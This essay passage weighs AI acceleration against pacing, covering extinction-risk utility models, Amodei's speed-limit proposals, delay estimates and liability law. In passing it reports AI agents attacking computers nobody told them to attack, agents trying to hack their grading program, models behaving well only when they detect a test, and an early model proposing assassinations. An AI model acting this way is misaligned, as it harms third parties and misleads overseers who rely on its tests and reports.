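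The curvature of utility, γ (gamma), determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. When γ is 2, utility is ū − 1/c, where c is consumption, and it can never exceed ū. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death.

Jones chooses ū to match the value that Americans appear to put on a year of life, which is around $250,000, or about six times what an average person consumes in a year. If today's consumption is set to 1 and γ is 2, then ū is 7 and an American's utility today is 6, which even infinite consumption would raise only to 7.

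In his first version of the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance of extinction. An extra year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth is worth more than the expected loss of life, which is true until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% divided by 1%). That ratio starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

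How fast it rises depends on γ. If γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit is a ratio of 5. America has already passed that, so society shouldn't use the AI at all.

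In the second version, society takes the whole risk at once, on the day it adopts AI. Jones calculates the highest risk it should accept in return for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, or for infinite consumption straight away. He also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
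|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because a longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does. Economists usually assume that γ is more than 1, so accelerationists have a weak case for taking a large risk with everyone's life if they can promise only prosperity, and a much better one if they can promise a cure for ageing. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With γ at 2, those estimates are at or above the largest risk that 10% growth alone would justify, but well below the largest risk that growth with longer lives would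 justify.

In Jones's model, caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. When he lowers the discount rate, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7% to 3% if people live no longer than before (with γ at 2). But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would enjoy longer lives too. This rise seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, in which concern for future generations made any avoidable risk unacceptable.

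The two disagree because Jones's society must adopt AI now or never, so refusing it denies longer lives to everyone who will ever be born. If society could wait twenty years for a safer version, only people who died in those years would miss out. Jones recognises that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses and economic growth that doesn't come from AI. Such growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk because people would become richer anyway. Houlden's corrected results include cases in which a pause is the best choice.

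In a later paper, Jones estimates how much society should spend to make AI safer, rather than whether it should adopt AI at all. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's national income per person. Even after allowing for the possibility that the spending would achieve little, he finds that in most of his scenarios it is worth spending at least 1% of national income every year on reducing the risk. In America that is about $850 a person, and the estimate leaves out the benefit to people not yet born. An accelerationist who accepts Jones's earlier table for its high figures should also accept these results, and would then have to support far more safety work than is now funded.

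### Who takes the gamble and who wins

The developers of a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, whereas a heart patient decides only for himself whether to have the operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be unreasonable, but he wants at least a solid majority to agree first. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

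An accelerationist can answer that nobody has asked the old and the sick whether they consent to a delay. That is a fair point, but most people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to be slow in offering a cure. This is why doctors may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if surgery would probably save the patient's life.

People's interests also differ with age. In the example with a 10% risk, a healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year gains from waiting if it cuts the risk by just 0.06 percentage points. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying that year gains only if it cuts the risk by almost 5 points. The average of 0.7 points suits neither of them. Bostrom argues that society should give extra weight to people who are worse off, and since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, this favours an earlier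 launch. In response to the objection that old people have already had their share of life, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, which shows that they valued the time they had left.

But few of the people who decide will be 80. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept even greater risks. A middle-aged executive who expects to die in thirty years unless superintelligence is developed has a reason to hurry that his grandchildren don't have.

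These models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that their view would lower the acceptable risk. If the two are treated as equivalent, Bostrom's simplest calculation would also justify killing just under 97% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, yet the equivalent gamble is arguably worse, because a failed launch would leave no survivors to have children and carry on.

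The benefits may also reach far fewer people than the risk does. Suppose only a tenth of humanity could get the treatment that extends life to 1,400 years, and everyone else kept their 40 years. The average would rise to 176 years, and the simple calculation would still allow a risk of up to 77%. But for the other nine-tenths, any risk would be a loss. Bostrom leaves aside which countries or companies would gain most.

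Accelerationists have some grounds for thinking that the gains would be widely shared. Andreessen cites Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and many medicines become cheap once their patents expire. Jones adds that poor people should be more willing than the rich to gamble for growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them. But that holds only if the growth reaches them. A worker who loses his job to AI and can't afford the new treatments runs the same risk of extinction as the owner of the data centre, with less of the benefit.

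### Cures without the most dangerous systems

In its reply to Andreessen, Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Few people are, but a limit on all frontier models would also limit the ones that medical researchers want to use. Such a limit would hold back medicine much less if narrower systems could provide most of the cures. The usual example of a narrower system is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has been very useful to biologists and does not raise fears of an AI takeover.

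Barnett thinks such systems will do much less for health than general-purpose AI agents that can do most kinds of human work. He argues that medical progress depends on the whole economy. Spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have produced the MRI scanner, which also required other industries, such as large-scale liquid helium production. He thinks the agents that could speed up the whole economy are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so people can't get the cures without the risk.

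But if he is right about the economy, the cures will also take a long time to arrive. New treatments need clinical trials, factories and trained staff, and people could prepare some of these with existing AI while they waited for the next model. Delaying frontier AI by a year might then postpone the cures by much less than a year. If it postponed them by three months, the bar in the example would drop from 0.7 percentage points to less than 0.2.

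Better medicine from safer AI systems would also reduce the risk of dying while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence with about the same risk of dying as they now face over less than ten years. He doubts that medicine will progress so quickly, partly because of clinical trials, but the possibility gives even people who care only about living longer a reason to put narrow medical AI first.

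Some forms of pacing would leave more AI available for medicine in the short run. Larsen and Dean's cap on research, for instance, would free computing power for customers, including hospitals and drug companies. Patients would get more help from existing models but wait longer for better ones. Whether they gained or lost overall would depend on how many of the cures they need could be found with today's models.

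## What extra time would buy

A delay saves lives overall only if it makes later AI systems safer, so anyone who proposes one has to explain how people would use the time. In the second half of 2026, many people who build frontier models tried to explain this.

### From an option to a request

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter later reached 1,386 signatures.

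The signatories' main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories saw "a real risk" that capabilities would then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. Governments and companies might need time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but each is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has a way to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop one.

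Stan reports that they wanted the option to slow down in case they needed it later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which was easy because it committed them to nothing. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, added a warning that the plan would work only if it was international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

Less than seven weeks later Amodei asked for the slowdown itself, for two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack, had also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions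 of dollars of damage.

The first of Amodei's three steps is the most developed. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees, so that they could inspect how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic immediately committed to this and named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example of a suitable evaluator. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). The second step is coordination among democracies, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says some of this would be legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

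Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator whom a company invites in can report a problem but can't make the company fix it.

### Time for what?

Accelerationists can reply that extra time has no value in itself. Patients will die waiting during a delay, and America's lead may shrink, while the benefit depends on research that nobody has done yet. If alignment researchers can't say which experiments they would run and why the results would help, they might know little more after a year's delay than they did before it.

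Amodei thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. The models of the time could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models are different because they misbehave in ways researchers can examine. If slowing down provided "an extra year or two" before models became critically powerful, he believes alignment work in that time could greatly reduce the risk.

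This is a large concession. Many people who signed the 2023 letter were as sure then as Amodei is now that the time had come, and an accelerationist can ask whether someone in 2029 will compare the models of 2026 to bacteria too. But researchers now have real failures they could spend a year studying, including AI agents that attacked the wrong targets and tried to hack the program grading them. A year may not be enough, and Amodei gives no figure for how much it would reduce the risk.

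Other people who want a slowdown think he is too optimistic. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says researchers will need more than a year or two to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Because the American lead is much shorter than that, doing so would probably also require an agreement with China.

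What extra time would achieve depends partly on who does the research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says that human alignment researchers are few and slow, so they would need a very long time to solve a hard problem alone. AI systems could do far more each month, provided the rules left them enough computing power and let researchers use capable models. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to make people more intelligent and have them solve the problem. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade. Copying human brains into software might be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

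Carlsmith thinks the first few years of extra time would be worth having. He accepts a break-even calculation much like the one for a year's delay, in which the risk must fall by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks that would be easy for a few years, while researchers do the easiest useful work, but perhaps not for decades.

Some uses of extra time don't depend on learning anything new about alignment. Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that passing a law can take longer than developing a new generation of models, so the law may be out of date when it takes effect. With more time, a legislature could finish its bill, and hospitals and banks could strengthen their defences. This is the best answer to the accelerationist objection, because people already know how to do these things. But it justifies a slowdown only if they would use the time to do them,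 and some organisations leave known security holes open for years.

### The speed limit and the six-week delay

In November Amodei proposed a law and announced some restrictions on his own company, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even one that a company used only internally. The power to block models would partly answer Karpf.

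The most original part is a limit on how quickly companies could use new AI models to build better ones. After finishing a model much more capable than its predecessors, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The company could still use its older models for research, so the rule would slow recursive self-improvement without banning it.

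Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents this as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals, though Amodei said the period might grow. Häggström, who wants development to stop, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After reading the new offer, he raised the slower speed from 50 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

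Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

How the company used those weeks is a small test of whether a developer can use extra time well. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams improving model capabilities to work such as alignment. According to The Straits Times, it also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is unclear from the count how many of these were serious, and nobody can yet measure what the alignment work achieved. Still,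 a foreign intelligence service needs only one exploitable flaw, so fixing flaws before training a more valuable model is a sensible use of six weeks.

### Why six weeks become three days

Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The estimate assumes that the company's other research continues.

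A training run that starts late can make up some of the lost time by using better methods. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a run that starts six weeks late needs about 11% less computing power. A run that would have taken 100 days then takes 89, so the new model is 31 days late instead of 42.

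During those 31 days, researchers can still use the previous model. If the new one would have made their work 10% faster (an invented figure), they lose about three days of research. Releasing the model a month late therefore delays the systems that come after it by only about three days.

A repeated wait has a larger effect, because each new model is a chance to speed up research and the company has to postpone that gain every time. Lifland gives these median estimates for waits that apply throughout the period of rapid self-improvement:

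| Length of each wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

He stresses that the figures for the longer waits are very uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even with those assumptions, the speed limit alone would provide less than half of the first year that Amodei wants for alignment. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on research compute comes much closer, with an estimated delay of about a year, and Lifland prefers caps for now.

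Competition further reduces the effect of one company's restraint. Suppose that Anthropic would have finished a model on 1 May but now finishes it on 12 June, and that OpenAI finishes an equally good one on 15 May. Anthropic's six-week delay then holds back the frontier by only two weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right that it could set Anthropic back substantially, but the closer the companies are, the less any one of them can slow the frontier by itself.

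One commenter on that post wondered whether even Anthropic had lost much, since it might have just finished pretraining other models and had plenty of later-stage training to do before its next pretraining run. Another replied that faking a delay after such a public announcement would be a serious risk, because an employee would probably expose it. Embedded evaluators could settle such doubts, which is one reason Amodei wants them.

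An accelerationist can conclude that Anthropic is giving up commercial advantage for almost no benefit. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy it, in what he calls a "race to the top". He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is some evidence that companies copy each other, at least when doing so requires little sacrifice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that its rivals respond to that too.

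### New models and sudden jumps

If researchers could learn little about today's models from the weaker ones of 2023, they may also learn little about superintelligence from today's. On this view, slowing down delays the systems that safety researchers most need to study, and it is better to build them and learn from them.

The objection is fairly strong against a ban on training new models but weaker against a waiting period. Anthropic's commitment, which Häggström quotes, covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Alignment researchers can therefore use a new model from the first day, and they get two weeks with it before Anthropic starts using it to help build its successor. Deciding which research counts is difficult, because some alignment techniques also make a model more capable.

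A long ban on training could also end with a sudden jump in capability. Suppose companies trained no frontier models for two years but kept looking for better methods. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the same chips would do the work of eight times as many by the end, and companies would also have bought more chips. The first model after the ban might be far more capable than the last one before it, and nobody would have had experience with the models in between. Companies outside the ban would benefit from better methods too. Carlsmith calculates that if the leader stopped, a developer with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years.

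Limiting research compute would reduce the jump, because finding better methods takes experiments, which need chips. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a slowdown for this reason. He also rejects a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged, and would keep restrictions at each new level of capability. Leicht calls it a blunder to stop AI and then restart from a worse position, but he supports pacing. He would combine limits on resources with mandatory safety standards and limits on how much progress developers may make at a time. So the danger of a jump is a good argument against a training ban with a fixed end date, but a much weaker one against pacing.

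### An accelerationist reason to slow down

Someone who wants the benefits of AI as soon as possible might still want pacing. The technology writer Venkatesh Rao defends it on those grounds in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), using the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The slogan adapts a military saying about people who hurry and then lose more time to their mistakes than they saved. The worry is that AI accidents and the public's reaction to them could delay the benefits far more than a slower pace would.

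Leicht makes a similar argument in political terms. The worst outcome for a techno-optimist is a crackdown in which the government comes close to nationalising AI or decides who may build and use it. He thinks this is most likely if AI advances so fast that it frightens politicians into drastic action. If they have no well-designed way to slow it down, he expects them to use crude methods, such as banning new models or closing a laboratory or two.

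How much delay an accelerationist should accept depends on how likely a crackdown is and how long it would last. Suppose a speed limit delays AI by five months and a crackdown would delay it by five years. The speed limit saves time on average if it lowers the probability of a crackdown by more than about 8 percentage points. If the speed limit delayed AI by only four weeks, a reduction of about 1.5 points would be enough. The calculation doesn't assume that AI could cause human extinction.

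Some powerful people in the industry already accept a mild slowdown. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers, and that Sacks, who is sceptical about recursive self-improvement, has made a similar point about using more of it for products. The companies may also have a commercial interest in slowing down. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) argues that rapid progress has caused them several business problems that slower progress would ease. Thompson thinks their concern about safety is sincere but rejects the premise behind it, preferring to trust people to solve problems as they arise. If he is right about the business problems, a slowdown would hurt the companies less than they imply. Their support for one would then be weaker evidence that they are making a sacrifice, but a slowdown would also be easier to achieve.

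The accelerationist case for pacing has two weak points. Pacing might not prevent the backlash, since voters who dislike data centres or fear for their jobs may be just as angry about AI that improves a little more slowly. And a government that can limit the speed of AI development can also lower the limit to almost nothing, so giving it that power might make a crackdown easier. Carlsmith worries about restrictions that become permanent and suggests sunset clauses, which end a rule unless lawmakers renew it. These would help end a law that had outlived its purpose, but a frightened Congress could still renew it.

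## The case that markets and liability will make AI safe

Many accelerationists think nobody needs the power to limit the speed of AI development, because companies already lose money when their systems misbehave. Customers leave, newspapers report accidents and injured people sue. On this view, if those losses are large enough, a company will pay for safety work to avoid them.

### Why safety might sell

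People buy AI systems to get work done, so a system that ignores their instructions is a bad product. An accounting firm won't keep paying for an agent that invents invoices, and a software company will drop one that deletes its database. Buyers should also become more demanding as agents take on longer jobs with less supervision, since each mistake can do more damage before anyone notices.

The best evidence for this argument is the success of training on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train it to give more answers like the ones people preferred. This helped turn models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions, and it made them safer. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, found it "totally amoral". At one point it proposed assassinations as the best way to slow down AI. OpenAI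 trained the public version to avoid such behaviour, and few businesses would have let the earlier one talk to their customers.

An alignment windfall is a safety measure that pays for itself, usually within a year. Training on human feedback is one example. Another comes from Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant. Its users stake their reputations on the answers, so Elicit breaks research tasks into small steps that people can check, which makes the product both more valuable and easier to supervise. A reputation for safety can also be good for business. Volvo sold cars for decades by advertising its crumple zones and airbags, and a careful laboratory may find it easier to hire good engineers.

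An alignment tax, the opposite of a windfall, is the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Training a model to resist malicious inputs can make it worse at ordinary tasks, and extra testing delays sales. But law and public opinion can turn a tax into a windfall. If a company expects to pay $100 million in damages for an accident that $10 million of testing would prevent, it saves money by testing.

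Barnett, who favours faster development, expects customers and the law to shape the values of AI systems more than the personal beliefs of people like Altman do, because a company that ignores its customers loses them to competitors. He also expects a long series of gradually better products, and doubts that there will be a single "first AGI" whose makers could impose their values on everyone. He concludes that market structure and institutions matter more than the character of a few executives. He grants that the high cost of developing AI leaves customers with few companies to choose from, which weakens their influence.

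This is a plausible account of whose wishes AI systems will serve, but Barnett assumes that researchers have solved the technical problem of making the systems serve anyone's wishes. He also counts regulation among the forces that will shape AI, so he isn't arguing that markets would be enough without it.

Aschenbrenner made a related argument in 2023. He predicted that society would not let a company deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity, so a company that wanted to profit from such a system would first have to show that it was safe. He compared the reaction he expected to the Covid lockdowns, which began only weeks after a time when hardly anyone seemed worried. But the pressure he had in mind comes largely from regulators and alarmed voters. An accelerationist who campaigns against putting that pressure on AI companies can't also rely on it to make AI safe.

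A more basic problem is that customers reward the safety they can see. They notice when a chatbot insults them, but not when an agent behaves well only because it has detected a test. A model that only appears to do what users want earns its developer as much as one that does, until the difference shows. Training on human feedback has the same weakness, because people can reward only what they can judge. Aschenbrenner himself warned that nobody could reliably check 100,000 lines of code too complicated for a human to follow.

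Customers also have little reason to pay to prevent harm to third parties, such as a hospital whose computers a criminal attacks using an AI model. And companies use their newest models internally before selling them, when no customers can complain.

### Sacks's advice to Anthropic and OpenAI

Sacks applied the market argument to the dispute over pacing on the weekend that Amodei published his September essay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier. He wrote that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them "to agree not to build it". But he told them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

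Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes Sacks also rejecting government approval of new models: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." Product liability is a producer's legal duty to pay for harm its product causes. Sacks thinks this duty and market pressure already discipline AI companies. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested fears of harm from AI were overblown and "becoming a panic".

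The word "cartel" has some basis. Antitrust law stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers would get less and pay more. A pact among the leading AI companies to delay better models might look much like such an agreement, whatever its purpose. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, SpaceXAI, alleging that they made one. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The people potentially harmed are paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

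The lawsuit makes Sacks's advice hard to follow. If Anthropic and OpenAI "agree" not to build something, they risk this kind of claim. If either slows down without an agreement, it may lose customers to the other. But the lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Sharing the results of safety tests is probably easier to defend in court than agreeing on launch dates.

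In *a guide to crafting a liability regime*, Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, makes the general case for punishing harm instead of regulating development, using fraud as its example. A government can prosecute people who commit fraud, or it can require everyone who builds a tool that might help with fraud to assess that risk in advance. The firm thinks prosecution addresses the problem directly, while assessments burden many people who will never harm anyone. This is convincing for fraud, where courts can usually deal with one case before the next does much more damage, but much less so for an accident that nobody could undo or pay for.

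### Regulatory capture

An approval process could also help the companies that ask for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting a model approved costs $20 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice the expense, but a start-up that has raised $40 million would spend half its money before it sold anything. The large company might welcome the rule even if it made nobody safer, and its experts would probably help write it.

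Sacks has long suspected Anthropic of this. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. A year later the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's response in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out.

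People who want more regulation share much of this distrust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

Like Sacks, Karpf doubts that evaluators such as METR are independent. He asks who would pay evaluators with desks at Anthropic, where he sees entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. If the company's backers paid them similar salaries, the evaluators would depend on those backers. If the evaluators earned a fifth as much, he expects that they would end up applying for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

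Karpf shares Sacks's suspicion but wants the government to set and enforce rules, whereas Sacks would leave safety to the companies, the market and the courts. Karpf agrees with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse", but supports a public structure for safety talks.

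Karpf has the stronger argument. Evidence that a company would profit from a rule is a good reason to read the rule carefully and keep the company from writing it. But a rule can enrich a company and still protect the public. A law requiring airbags, for example, would have helped a carmaker that already fitted them. Lawmakers can also spare start-ups most of the cost by applying strict rules only to the largest developers. Big companies can turn liability law to their advantage too, by lobbying for a cap on damages or by fighting each lawsuit until the other side runs out of money.

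Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied to Sacks's remark by observing that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. This answers the fear that regulation would ruin the AI industry, but not the fear that it would leave a few giants in control. Aviation, for example, is successful and closely regulated, but two companies make most of the large passenger jets.

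### How liability works and what American law offers

*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* uses the standard textbook example of a railway whose engines throw sparks that set fire to farmers' crops. Suppose that a line earns $10 million a year and its fires do $3 million of damage. If the railway has to compensate the farmers, it will keep the line running, because it still makes $7 million. It will also buy a $1 million device that prevents $2 million of the damage. If the fires did $12 million of damage and nothing could prevent them, it would close the line. A ban would have closed the profitable line too, and a regulator would have needed to know about the device to require it.

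How well this works depends on what the farmers have to prove. Under a negligence rule, they must show that the railway failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the railway pays even if it was careful. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger, whose owner is responsible in many places for any injuries it causes, whatever precautions the owner took.

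The owner of a tiger is liable if it hurts someone, however careful the owner was. The law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely to treat AI the same way under current law, at least if they consider it socially useful. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), he says people harmed by AI would have to prove negligence, which is harder while nobody has settled what reasonable care means for an AI developer. He still thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

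Even product liability may not apply to AI. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) says that courts are unsure whether an AI model counts as a product and that developers argue it doesn't. Software companies have also long avoided liability through disclaimers in their contracts. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that courts threw out such disclaimers for physical goods decades ago, but they survive for software, which customers accept "as is". This weakens Sacks's claim that product liability already disciplines AI companies. He would have a stronger case if he proposed extending it to them.

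Lawsuits can deter a company even when the damages are small. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites studies in which the reputational risk of litigation deterred companies more than the money did. Negligence suits are especially damaging to reputations because plaintiffs have to dig up what the company knew and did. OpenAI faces about a dozen suits over deaths, mental distress and other harm, and in several of them the families allege that it rushed its safety tests to beat a rival's launch. These cases support the market argument, since customers and investors can punish a company only for what they find out. Courts can also act now, whereas federal regulation of frontier AI would probably have to wait for Congress, as Lawfare notes.

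Critics disagree about whether a negligence suit could challenge the decision to build a dangerous system in the first place. LawAI expects courts to ask only whether a company used well-established safety methods, much as they ask whether a driver was drunk but not whether he needed such a heavy car. A company that used every known method would then escape liability, even if none could have made the system safe. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find a company negligent for releasing a system whose remaining risk is unreasonably high. He argues that society tolerates the ordinary risks of driving but has no similar custom of tolerating the release of a dangerous AI system.

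### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability fails more predictably when an accident would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a company can earn an extra $1 billion by launching a model early, but doing so adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $5 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would wait. But a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than $50 billion. Its expected loss is 1% of that, or $0.5 billion, so it launches early and expects a net gain of $0.5 billion. Other people bear the remaining $4.5 billion of expected harm.

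The company would wait only if it were worth more than $100 billion. The leading developers are worth far more than that, so liability could deter them from this launch. But it may not deter them from risking a disaster that does more harm than they could pay for, or one that leaves nobody alive to sue. For example, a company worth $1 trillion that could gain $20 billion from a launch with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm would expect to lose only $10 billion, a tenth of the expected harm, so it could still expect to profit from launching.

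An example from Ramakrishnan shows how this affects spending on safety. A company with $5 billion in assets might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and it can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures under strict liability:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus the company's expected loss | Cost plus everyone's expected loss |
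|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

The company does best with the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for society. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence, under which a company that takes reasonable care may owe nothing. If the company were sure that a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, it would choose that one, because it would pay $50 million instead of the $60 million it expects to pay with the basic one. But if the court required the comprehensive programme, the company would have to pay $200 million to avoid that $60 million, so it would choose the basic one. In his example, negligence can therefore improve the company's choice, but it doesn't lead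 the company to choose the safest programme.

Strict liability can also deter too much, because a company would pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. At that rate, the company's $1 billion gain would mean a benefit of $50 billion to society, ten times the expected harm, but a company liable for all the harm would still wait. The more accelerationists stress benefits that companies don't collect, the weaker they should want liability to be, but only strong liability could replace the regulation they oppose.

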